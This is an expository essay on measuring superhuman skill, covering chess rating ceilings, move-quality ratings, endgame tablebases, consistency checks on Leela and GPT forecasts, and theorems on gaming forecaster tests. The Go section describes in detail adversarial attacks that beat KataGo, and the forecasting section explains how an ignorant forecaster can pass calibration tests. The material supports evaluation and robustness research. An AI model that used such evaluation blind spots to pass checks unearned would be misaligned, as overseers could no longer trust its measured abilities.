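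Converting a score into a rating also assumes that one number per player can predict results against every opponent. A rating is fitted to results against a whole pool, and a player limited to 75% against Stockfish might score better against the other engines than a 191-point lead over Stockfish would predict. Its fitted rating could then be more than 191 points above Stockfish's, even if Regan's premise is true.

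### The luck of a random player

Comparing a perfect player with a much weaker one gives a bound on the perfect player's rating without relying on Stockfish. doctorsplendiferous (2021) points out in *God's Chess Rating* that a player who picks moves at random will, very rarely, play a whole game without a mistake. If chess is a draw, that game is a draw even against a perfect player. The random player's expected score is therefore above zero, so the rating gap is finite.

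Suppose there are 35 legal moves in each position, at least one of them always holds the draw, and the random player makes 40 moves. Its expected score is at least ½ × (1/35)⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶³, and the gap is at most

400 × log₁₀(2 × 35⁴⁰) ≈ 24,800 points.

The figure of 24,520 given in a forum post comes from rounding too early. If chess is instead a forced win for White, the random player wins the same tiny share of its games with White, so the bound doesn't change. Using a weak player who chooses at random among three sensible moves gives a lower figure.

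| The weak player chooses among | Gap, 40-move game | Gap, 64-move game |
|---|---|---|
| 35 legal moves | 24,800 | 39,600 |
| 3 sensible moves | 7,750 | 12,300 |

Each extra move adds 618 points to the top row and 191 to the bottom one, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed length of the game. That length is also the weakest assumption, because a perfect player has good reason to keep a game going until a random opponent makes a mistake. Legal games can last more than 5,000 moves, and at that length the top row would exceed three million points. The bottom row has another problem, because it requires a guarantee that one of the three sensible moves is always good enough.

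The random-player argument gives an upper bound by counting moves. No match could check this bound, because the random player would need to play around 10⁶² games to expect its first draw.

### Extending the curves

Most estimates of the rating of perfect play extend a trend. Strong players draw with each other more often than weak players do, so one can plot draw rates against ratings and extend the line to 100%. doctorsplendiferous did this with people and engines together and got 5,237. He offers it as a lower bound, because the true curve should flatten as it approaches 100%. In the TalkChess discussion *Perfect play*, Tsvetkov bets on a figure well above 6,000. Another contributor there used only engines whose opponents were rated within 20 points of them, and his line reached 100% at 4,400. A third got about 4,450 by adding up the engine Komodo's shrinking gains in strength.

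Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that no player will pass 4,000, because a strong enough opponent can always steer the game into a draw and so nobody can win often enough to climb further. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should be at 4,000. A reader who extrapolated draw rates around 2010 wrote in with an estimate of 3,700 or 3,800.

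Extrapolating from search depth gives much higher estimates. When the engine Houdini played against itself at different depths, each extra half-move of search (one move by one player) added about 66 rating points, and a search of 20 half-moves corresponded to a rating of about 2,894. At the same rate, a search of 80 half-moves, enough to reach the end of a 40-move game, would have a rating of about 6,900, and a search to the end of a 64-move game would have a rating of about 10,000.

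Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the gain from searching deeper changes with depth. In a similar experiment with an older engine, Fritz 6, the gain from another half-move fell from 169 points at a depth of 6 to 84 at a depth of 12. If the gain kept halving every six half-moves, all further half-moves together would add about 690 points. If it stayed at 84 up to a depth of 80, they would add about 5,700. The data end long before the two projections separate, so they cannot show which is closer. The estimates also use different rating scales, which could easily account for a few hundred points.

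Recent draw rates fit the straight lines badly. Uski, in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, played Stockfish 17.1 against a development version, without prepared openings. The engines drew 98 games out of 100 with a minute each, and all 100 with two minutes each. "Chess is solved," he wrote. If the draw rate reaches 100% only at a rating of 4,400 or 5,237, engines rated around 3,600 should not be drawing every game. This seems likelier to be because two versions of Stockfish share most of their blind spots than because perfect play is nearer than the lines imply. When both versions misjudge a position, neither may lose because of it. Norm Pollock, in the *Perfect play* discussion, wanted to leave out games between related engines for this reason. Even between these two versions, by the rule of three, 100 straight draws are consistent with a decisive game as often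 as about once in 33.

### Perfect players that don't win

These estimates assume that perfect play has a single rating, but two players who never err can have very different ratings. A player with complete knowledge of chess could pick at random among the moves that keep the draw, so from the opening position it might push a rook's pawn as readily as a central one. *What if chess would be solved?*, an essay on Lichess, gives an endgame where White has all the winning chances but Black has a fortress. White can keep pressing or immediately give up the queen for a rook. Both moves draw, so perfect knowledge gives no reason to prefer either, but any human player would keep pressing.

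Such a player would punish every losing mistake, so it would do well against opponents who make many of them unprompted. It would pose few problems for Stockfish. If it won 2% of their games and drew the rest, it would score 0.51 and be rated 7 points above Stockfish. If human grandmasters drew nearly every game against it, it would end up with roughly a grandmaster's rating. The blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical perfect player with 12 wins, no losses and 123,765 draws against an almost perfect one, which would put them about 0.03 rating points apart. Ratings near the ceiling may therefore bunch together even when players differ in their knowledge of chess, and a small gap to the best possible rating wouldn't show that an engine's knowledge is nearly complete.

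A player that wants a high rating should look for positions its opponents handle badly. Engines that start without some of their pieces have become very good at this. The Leela Chess Zero project has versions trained to play people at such *odds*, including one that starts without its queen. A flawless opponent would surely win from there, so a table of perfect results would list nearly all of the engine's early moves as equally lost. The engine wins anyway by keeping the position confusing. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to do so.

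Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, reports a survey of games in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025). It found that a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even with the queenless engine when it had White, and 2607 when it had Black. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, drew a match against it in bullet, the fastest form of chess. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura then lost two blitz matches, 14–2 to a version without a knight and 9½–4½ to one without a rook.

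Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, which uses Stockfish to grade moves, and that some people lost with 90–92%. Time pressure accounts for part of this. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the project offered titled players a prize for beating an engine that played without either knight, at three minutes a game with no added time. It expected only a player at about the level of the world's elite to win the prize.

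These results are useful evidence of how far engines are ahead of people in fast games. They are much weaker evidence of how far engines are from perfect play, because the queenless engine depends on its opponent's mistakes. They also cast some doubt on the idea that a single number can describe a player's strength, since a style that beats grandmasters from a lost position would work poorly against Stockfish.

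### Rating the moves

Regan also estimates the ceiling by looking at moves instead of results. Regan and Haworth (2011) proposed using engines to rate players by the quality of their decisions. Results depend partly on luck when an opponent blunders, and the meaning of a rating can drift as the pool of players changes. Moves also provide more data, because the 100 games a top player might play in a year contain around 3,000 useful moves.

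The method mainly uses two measurements. The first is how often the player chose the engine's top move, which ranges from about 35% for novices to just over 60% for world champions. The second is the average error, meaning how many pawns worse the engine evaluates the chosen move than its own. Regan scales errors down when one side is well ahead, because players at every level appear to make larger mistakes there. He then fits a line relating average error to official ratings and uses it to estimate a rating for any set of moves. The fit in Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) uses almost three million positions and is remarkably good. For the 12 regular games of the 2016 world championship match, the estimates are 2890 ± 125 for Sergey Karjakin and 2835 ± 135 for Magnus Carlsen.

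If the line is right, extending it to an average error of zero gives the rating of a player who makes no mistakes. That estimate depends on choices that hardly affect how well the line fits the data.

| Measurement | Rating at "perfection" |
|---|---|
| Raw error, 2016 | at most 3,200 |
| Scaled error, 2016 | nearly 3,400 |
| Scaled error, 2018 data, straight line | under 3,300 |
| Scaled error, 2018 data, curve | about 3,500 |
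| Scaled error, late 2024 data, straight line | 3,193 |
| 100% agreement with the engine, 2025 data | above 5,000 |

Several of these figures are lower than the ratings engines already had. Regan remarks in *A Strange Horizon* (2019) that "we'd appear to have computers rated higher than perfection". A curve fitted to the agreement data gave an even less plausible result. It peaked at a rating near 3000, with agreement just under 75%, then fell to about 1950, the level of a decent club player, at perfect agreement.

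That 75% is about the rate at which strong engines agree with each other. Even a single engine sometimes chooses a different move when given more time, as it must if the extra time is to improve its play. A player could therefore agree completely with the judge and still not play perfectly. If a stronger player finds a move that the judge has underrated, the judge records it as an error.

A small test in the comments on *Truth From Zero?* shows the effect. Regan used a separate copy of Stockfish to analyze the ten published AlphaZero games, all wins over Stockfish. The copy agreed with 57% of AlphaZero's moves and 72% of the loser's, so the loser played better if judged by agreement alone. The average errors were nearly equal, at 0.023 and 0.024 pawns. Regan thought ten games were too few to support any conclusion, and the engine used for the analysis was closely related to the losing one.

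A reader of *When Data Serves Turkey* suggested that the rating at zero error is the judging engine's own rating and has nothing to do with perfect chess. Regan partly agreed, saying that the figure represents perfect play as that engine judges it, but added that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered it. If the figure simply tracked the judge's strength, a stronger judge should have raised it. The objection in its simple form therefore seems wrong, though it is hard to see what the figure does measure.

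In the 2025 notes, Regan estimates, without formal measurement, that the judging engine is rated about 3100–3200 when run with limited time and depth. It scored over 75% against an engine whose programmer rated it at about 2900, which implies that the judging engine is rated at least about 3090. Regan's method can distinguish players up to about 3100, but above that noise hides the differences, and he wants anyone who quotes a higher figure from these data to provide other evidence. The method is good enough for catching cheats, since the best human players are rated below 2900, but it can't measure Stockfish, for much the same reason that Kasparov couldn't rate Deep Blue from its moves.

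### Endgame tablebases

Some chess endgames have been solved. An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach checkmate or a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first.

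Endgame tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *Op1*, Lichess describes a partial set for eight pieces, which covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. The partial set takes up 63 tebibytes. Complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game starts with 32 pieces.

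The tables show how much strong players miss. At a critical moment in a famous 1984 endgame between Karpov and Kasparov, one bishop move was Black's only way to draw. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a table lookup now confirms it. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and Regan wrote in 2017 that no engine would find many of those moves without the tables.

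Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) ran the same test on engines in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. They gave both programs millions of positions with three to five pieces and counted every move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. When the programs used only their neural networks, without looking ahead, Stockfish made such mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Both erred most often in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, Stockfish in 9.6% of them and Leela in 4.6%. Searching just 400 positions per move greatly reduced the mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it.

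These are exact error rates, which no other method in chess can supply. But they come from weakened engines in very simple positions, and an engine with the tables attached would score 100% without being any better at openings. University of Alberta (2024) slides on the same line of research state that researchers can estimate closeness to perfect play in particular endgames, but "in general: no".

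### Driving and diagnosis

David Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks ceilings like these will hide superhuman skill well outside games. *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* begins with chess, where engines too strong for grandmasters to grade can still be compared by playing each other, but driving and medicine have no such contest.

He argues that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than people but keep to the speed limit, so they might be just as safe at twice the speed and nobody would know. This seems right for ordinary traffic, which gives only a lower bound on what the car can do. A test track could raise that bound, much as Fishtest's unbalanced openings revealed differences between engines that level positions had hidden.

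His other claim about driving is weaker. He doubts that anyone could tell a car that avoids accidents caused by other drivers from one that doesn't, but a count of all crashes, whoever was at fault, would show the difference over enough miles. By the rule of three, testers need 300 million miles without a serious crash to show that a car has fewer than one per 100 million miles, and three billion to show that it is ten times safer. A large fleet could eventually drive that far if its software stayed the same throughout.

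Diagnosis looks more like Regan's problem with the judging engine. Suppose experts find 50 cancers in 1,000 scans, and another 10 patients have cancers that no expert can see. If the experts' labels are the answer key, a model that finds all 60 is marked down for 10 false alarms, while a model that copies the experts gets a perfect score. Manheim notes that the missing cancers would show up later, if anyone checked. After a year or so, it would be clear that the copying model had missed a sixth of the cases. The limit on measurable skill here comes from the answer key, and waiting removes it. But if doctors act on the warnings and treat the 10 patients early, the cancers may never develop, and only a biopsy could show that the model was right.

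He makes a stronger claim about treatment, and it goes too far. He says doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, so they "would not be able to tell at all" that it was better. But a randomized trial could compare recovery rates under the model's plan and the doctor's without anyone understanding the prescription. Someone would have to approve the trial, though, and stranger advice would make approval harder to get. Even in a trial, it would be hard to tell strong models apart when ordinary care already works well. If 98 in 100 patients recover anyway, a model that saves one of the other two and a model that saves both differ by only one patient in a hundred.

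## Superhuman Go and chess programs with faults their ratings missed

Researchers built a weak player of the board game Go that beats one of the strongest Go programs, KataGo. Rating lists can't rule out such a result. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is free and learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Users measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

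Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. They estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 rating points above the best human player.

### An opponent built to beat KataGo

The researchers started with a small, untrained network, the attacker, and had it play against frozen copies of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so they began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the attacker was winning often enough, they switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

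The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was losing under the official scoring, and won 99.9% of games. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, then trained a second attacker against the patched program. That training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own, and the second attacker found a different fault.

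The second attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed loop of its own stones, and the attacker gradually surrounds that loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop with moves that a person would find after a few months of play, but it usually doesn't, and the attacker wins by capturing the loop. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

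| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

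The attacker plays poorly against people. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up with a novice's rank, and it lost to one of the researchers, who was a novice. The Elo formula can't account for both these losses and the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo. That score puts it about 620 points above KataGo, and so more than 1,200 above the best human, who should then beat it less than once in a thousand games.

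People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur. Other players have since used it against several other leading programs, so KataGo isn't the only program with the fault.

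### Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such loops. By May 2023, the original attacker no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the usual type of neural network caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against all three.

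| Defence | New attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Loop positions added to training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The compute used to train the last attacker was not small relative to its target's, because the transformer program had received little training. But the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against that program at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the fault comes from the self-play training these programs share, in which a program plays only copies of itself and rarely encounters a loop under attack.

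They also found a fault that doesn't involve loops. One attacker got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched more deeply.

The nine-round defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one, a difference of about 115 rating points, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have rejected the hardened network.

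A more recent defence mixes transformer layers with the usual ones. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes the program stronger and considerably less vulnerable to the original attacker. The 2025 version of the work, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues), reports that the win rate rose from 53.6% to 60.9% on the full-size board. Strength and resistance improved together, which is encouraging, but the earlier defences also did well against existing attackers and failed only when somebody trained a new one.

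### What an average leaves out

KataGo's rating predicted its results well against the opponents it had been meeting. Suppose a program scores 90% against a field of 100 equally rated opponents, and then one of them learns an attack that cuts the program's score against it to 3%. The program's average falls to 89.1%, and its rating drops by 16 points. The new rating would make it look slightly weaker against everybody, even though its results had changed against only one opponent.

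This bears on Regan's argument about the ceiling in chess, which depends on Stockfish averaging at least 25% against every possible opponent. KataGo with 4,096 visits is far stronger than any person, yet it scored 2.7% against a novice. That figure doesn't carry over to Stockfish, which plays a different game and searches differently. But years of match results didn't reveal KataGo's weakness, and it's hard to see why they would reveal a similar one in Stockfish.

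Losses are easier to interpret than wins when the question is how well an agent does against its worst-case opponent. One attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo proves that KataGo can't guarantee a win rate above 3% against every opponent, however many other games it has won. This upper bound assumes only that KataGo was trying to win, which nobody doubts. As with Regan's premise, no series of games can prove the matching lower bound.

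Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness by the least computing needed to train a successful attacker, and this measure has the same asymmetry. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on that amount. The computing used to train the program itself also sets an upper limit, since a copy would win half the games. Failed attacks set no lower limit, because a better method might succeed with less.

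### Contradictions as proof of error

Training the second attacker required a game with a clear winner and the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a test that needs neither a winner nor that much computation. The evaluator finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the evaluator can't tell which.

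Chess offers many such relations. Swapping the colours and mirroring the board leaves the player to move with the same prospects. Rotating or reflecting the board also preserves them if there are no pawns or castling. Playing the only legal move or the best move shouldn't change the evaluation. Fluri and colleagues tested these relations on Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used 200,000 artificial positions for the rotations and reflections of pawnless boards, and 400,000 positions from a database of games for each of the other checks. The table shows how often the scores before and after each change differed by more than a given amount.

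| Change to the position | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a pawnless board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping colours and mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two positions have the same true value and the engine's scores for them differ by 0.5, at least one score must be wrong by 0.25 or more. A club player can detect such an error in an engine no human can beat. Checks that involve playing a move give weaker evidence of a fault than the others, because the engine can search slightly further into the game once the move is made, an advantage it doesn't get from rotating the board.

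Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also contradicted itself, although most of its differences were small.

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that were current in 2023 on 380 forecasting questions, mostly about events years away. They gave each check a violation score between 0 and 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

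| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because its score is the square root of the discrepancy. A gap of only 0.04 between two products of probabilities counts as a strong violation there, while the gap in the first row has to exceed 0.2. Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

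Even when a contradictory forecast scores well, a consistent one would have scored better. Say a model gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%. Lowering both by 10 points reduces the total squared error by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. The evaluator can therefore tell, without waiting years for the answers, that the model could forecast better.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. An engine that scored every position as a draw, or a forecaster that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question, would never contradict itself. Passing one check is also weak evidence of passing the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Training a model to pass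 known checks might remove the contradictions they detect without correcting the underlying errors.

The method has since spread to language models that judge chess positions, whose stability under geometric changes is the subject of *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

### Are the faults too rare to matter?

Wang and colleagues call loops like KataGo's "very uncommon in normal play". Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

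The chess faults are a little more common. If Leela meets 40 positions in a game, the rates for recommended moves imply a contradiction above 0.25 about once in 12 games and one above 0.5 about once in 80. Leela was searching only 400 positions per move. Many of these contradictions wouldn't change the result, but one could have. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. When Leela evaluated the position after that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero.

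These are the frequencies when nobody is trying to produce the fault. Pelrine examined ten games that the Go attacker had lost and found that it had still created a loop, or come within one stone of creating one, in every game. Fluri and colleagues also replaced their random chess positions with a search that kept and varied the positions where Leela's outputs were most contradictory. The search found large contradictions up to nine times as often.

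Whether a rare fault matters therefore depends on who chooses the positions. One can ignore it when predicting KataGo's results against ordinary players, because the rating already reflects any losses it causes. If KataGo played a thousand ordinary games without a loss, the rule of three would put its rate of losing below 0.3%. That bound would apply only to games against similar opponents, which excludes anyone who has read about the attack.

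## Forecasters and fund managers judged only by what happens

A game of Go has a winner even if nobody watching understands the moves. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is harder to score, because neither a wet day nor a dry one contradicts it. People who judge forecasters therefore look at long records of predictions and outcomes. They usually know less about the subject than the forecasters claim to, and somebody who knows nothing could build a record that looks like skill.

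### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, for example. The *calibration score* is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the day's forecast and the share of rainy days among all days with that same forecast, so a perfect score is zero.

Suppose that 500 days have an 80% chance of rain and another 500 have a 20% chance, in no obvious order. It rains on 400 of the wetter days and 100 of the drier ones. An expert can tell the two kinds of day apart each morning. A novice can't, and says 50% every day. A third forecaster can tell them apart but is overconfident, and says 100% or 0%.

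| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Novice (always 50%) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. It is the sum of the calibration score and the *refinement score*, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. The novice is perfectly calibrated but useless. The overconfident forecaster is poorly calibrated but has a better Brier score than the novice. Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% for each rainy day and 0% for each dry day has a Brier score of 0, while one who always says 50% has a score of 0.25, though both are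 perfectly calibrated.

If testers drop calibration and use the Brier score alone, they need to know how predictable the weather is. Otherwise they can't tell whether a score of about 0.25 comes from a poor forecaster or a hard subject, since even the best possible expert would get that score if the weather were a series of fair coin tosses.

### Passing without knowing anything

The novice's 50% works only where it rains half the time. With a little more effort, a forecaster can pass some tests whatever the weather. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a test that compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. The forecaster starts with 50%. Each day after that, the forecaster says 100% if the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. The two totals never differ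 by more than half a day, so after 100 days the averages are within half a percentage point of each other.

Calibration is harder to fake because it checks every level of forecast separately. Any deterministic forecasting rule will fail on some sequence of weather. For example, if it rains whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain and stays dry otherwise, rain follows every low forecast and dry weather follows every high one. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated the problem as a game against Nature, game theory's term for whatever determines the outcomes. They proved that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated, with high probability, on every sequence, even if Nature knows the forecaster's method, as long as it doesn't know how the random choices will fall.

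Foster later found a shorter proof, which Carvajal simplified in *Statistical Calibration*. An example shows the main step. Suppose the forecaster has announced 45% on 100 days and 55% on another 100, and it rained on 54 of the "45%" days and 46 of the "55%" days. The boundary between the two forecasts is 50%. Compared with that rate, the "45%" days had 4 rainy days too many and the "55%" days had 4 too few. The forecaster now tosses a coin to decide which of the two to announce.

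- If it rains, announcing 45% raises that forecast's error from 4 to 4.5, while announcing 55% lowers the other error from 4 to 3.5.
- If it stays dry, announcing 45% lowers its error to 3.5, while announcing 55% raises its error to 4.5.

The sum of the squared errors starts at 32 and moves to either 36.25 or 28.25. The average is 32.25 whether or not it rains, so Nature can't make the errors grow faster. At a quarter of a point a day, the sum would be about 2,500 after 10,000 days, so the error at any one level of forecast would be at most 50 days, or 0.5% of the total. The errors grow with the square root of the number of days, so they shrink toward zero as a share of the record.

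The forecaster can always find a safe choice like this. The lowest forecast on the scale can never prove too high, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the highest can never prove too low. Somewhere on the scale there must be either a forecast whose record is already in order or two neighbours that err in opposite directions. (If their errors are unequal, the forecaster announces the worse one less often.)

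### Any test that true experts pass

Sandroni proved in 2003 that a much wider range of tests shares calibration's weakness. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) restates his conditions. The test must use only forecasts and outcomes, give a result after a finite number of periods, and have at least, say, a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. For every such test, some randomized method that needs no knowledge of the weather has at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes.

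The proof uses the minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nature picks a sequence of weather. The forecaster picks a *theory*, which gives a probability of rain for each day after every possible history, and wins if the theory passes the test. Suppose Nature has to choose by lottery and reveal the odds in advance. Those odds are a theory of the weather, so the forecaster can announce them, which makes the forecaster a true expert who wins 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomize loses nothing by having to commit first. So the forecaster can also win 95% of the time with no information about Nature's choice, by picking a theory from the right lottery. To find that lottery, the forecaster must know the test and may need an enormous amount of computation, but doesn't need to know any meteorology.

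Olszewski and Sandroni replaced the finite deadline with a weaker condition called *future-independence*. The verdict on any day may depend only on the weather and forecasts up to that day, not on what the theory predicts for later days or would have predicted had the weather been different. A tester who receives one forecast at a time can only run tests of this kind. To apply the minimax theorem to infinitely many theories, Olszewski and Sandroni restrict the forecaster to a finite set of probabilities each day, which lowers the 95% by an arbitrarily small amount. Their result holds even if the tester can collect data forever.

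The result can also be stated in terms of contracts. Suppose a forecaster whose theory fails the test loses the equivalent of $1,000, and the test wrongly rejects a true expert 5% of the time. The expert's expected loss is $50, so the expert will want at least that much to take part. An ignorant forecaster who plans for the worst possible weather faces a risk barely above 5%, and so will accept any payment above $50. Changing the payment or the penalty doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters, because any terms that attract the expert also attract them.

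The result depends heavily on the requirement that true experts pass "whatever the probabilities are". A rule that rejected every Brier score above 0.2 would reject a novice, but it would also reject an expert on coin tosses. A tester who knows something about the subject can sometimes do better, and Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem doesn't extend to cases where the true probability is known to lie outside some middle range. Suppose the chance of rain is always at least 80% or at most 20%. The tester can ask the forecaster to name the likelier outcome each day and require 70% of the answers to be right over a long record. An expert will average at least 80%, while a novice will average 50% if the two kinds of day come in random order.

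### Catching the impostor

Olszewski and Sandroni show that a test can have any two of these three properties, but not all three: it rarely rejects the truth, it is future-independent, and an ignorant forecaster can't be nearly sure of passing it. A tester who wants the third property must therefore give up one of the first two or change the setting.

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, gave up future-independence and required the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start. For each theory, the tester picks a set of weather sequences that has probability 1 under that theory but is so small, in a technical sense, that it has probability 0 under most rival theories. If the theory gives every day an independent 30% chance of rain, the set could be all sequences in which the share of rainy days settles at 30%. Dekel and Feinberg proved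 that for some test of this kind, whatever lottery over theories an impostor uses, there are infinitely many sequences on which the impostor is certain to fail. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics leave undecided. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that doesn't need this assumption.

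These tests seem impractical. They can be set up to reject a bad theory in finite time, at a small risk of rejecting a true one, but they can never pass a good theory in finite time. The observed sequence may also not be one on which the impostor fails. Few experts could write down what they would predict after every possible history.

Keeping the test secret helps somewhat, because no way of randomizing over theories lets an ignorant forecaster reliably pass every reasonable test at once. But if the tester picks a test at random and the forecaster knows the probabilities, the minimax argument applies again.

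Fortnow and Vohra instead asked how much computation an impostor would need. One of their tests reads the wet and dry days as binary digits that might spell out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,051 and then 83 and 97. The test rejects a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave them less than a 5% chance. A true expert fails less than 5% of the time, because the expert's forecasts match the true chances. To pass on every sequence, an impostor must give the correct factors of any number at least a 5% chance. Anyone could then factor large numbers by drawing guesses from the impostor's forecasts and checking them by multiplication, which would take about 20 guesses on average. Fortnow and Vohra considered an efficient method of factoring unlikely to exist. To pass another of their tests, a forecaster must be able to solve problems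 thought to be much harder than factoring.

The impostor in Sandroni's theorem may need an impractical amount of computing power, but only for tests built around hard puzzles. *Can theories be tested?* proves that if an efficient algorithm generates the outcomes, an efficient forecaster who knows nothing can pass every efficient test that informed forecasters pass. Rain and share prices don't usually encode factoring problems, so limits on computing power seem to offer little protection against impostors in practice.

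Testing a second forecaster alongside the first can reveal much more. In the example above, the novice's 50% is a correct theory as long as nobody can tell the two kinds of day apart, because an equal chance of an 80% day or a 20% day gives a 50% chance overall. This is how the minimax argument protects an ignorant forecaster, and it stops working when an expert who can tell the days apart forecasts the same days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* and Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, both from 2008, use this idea.

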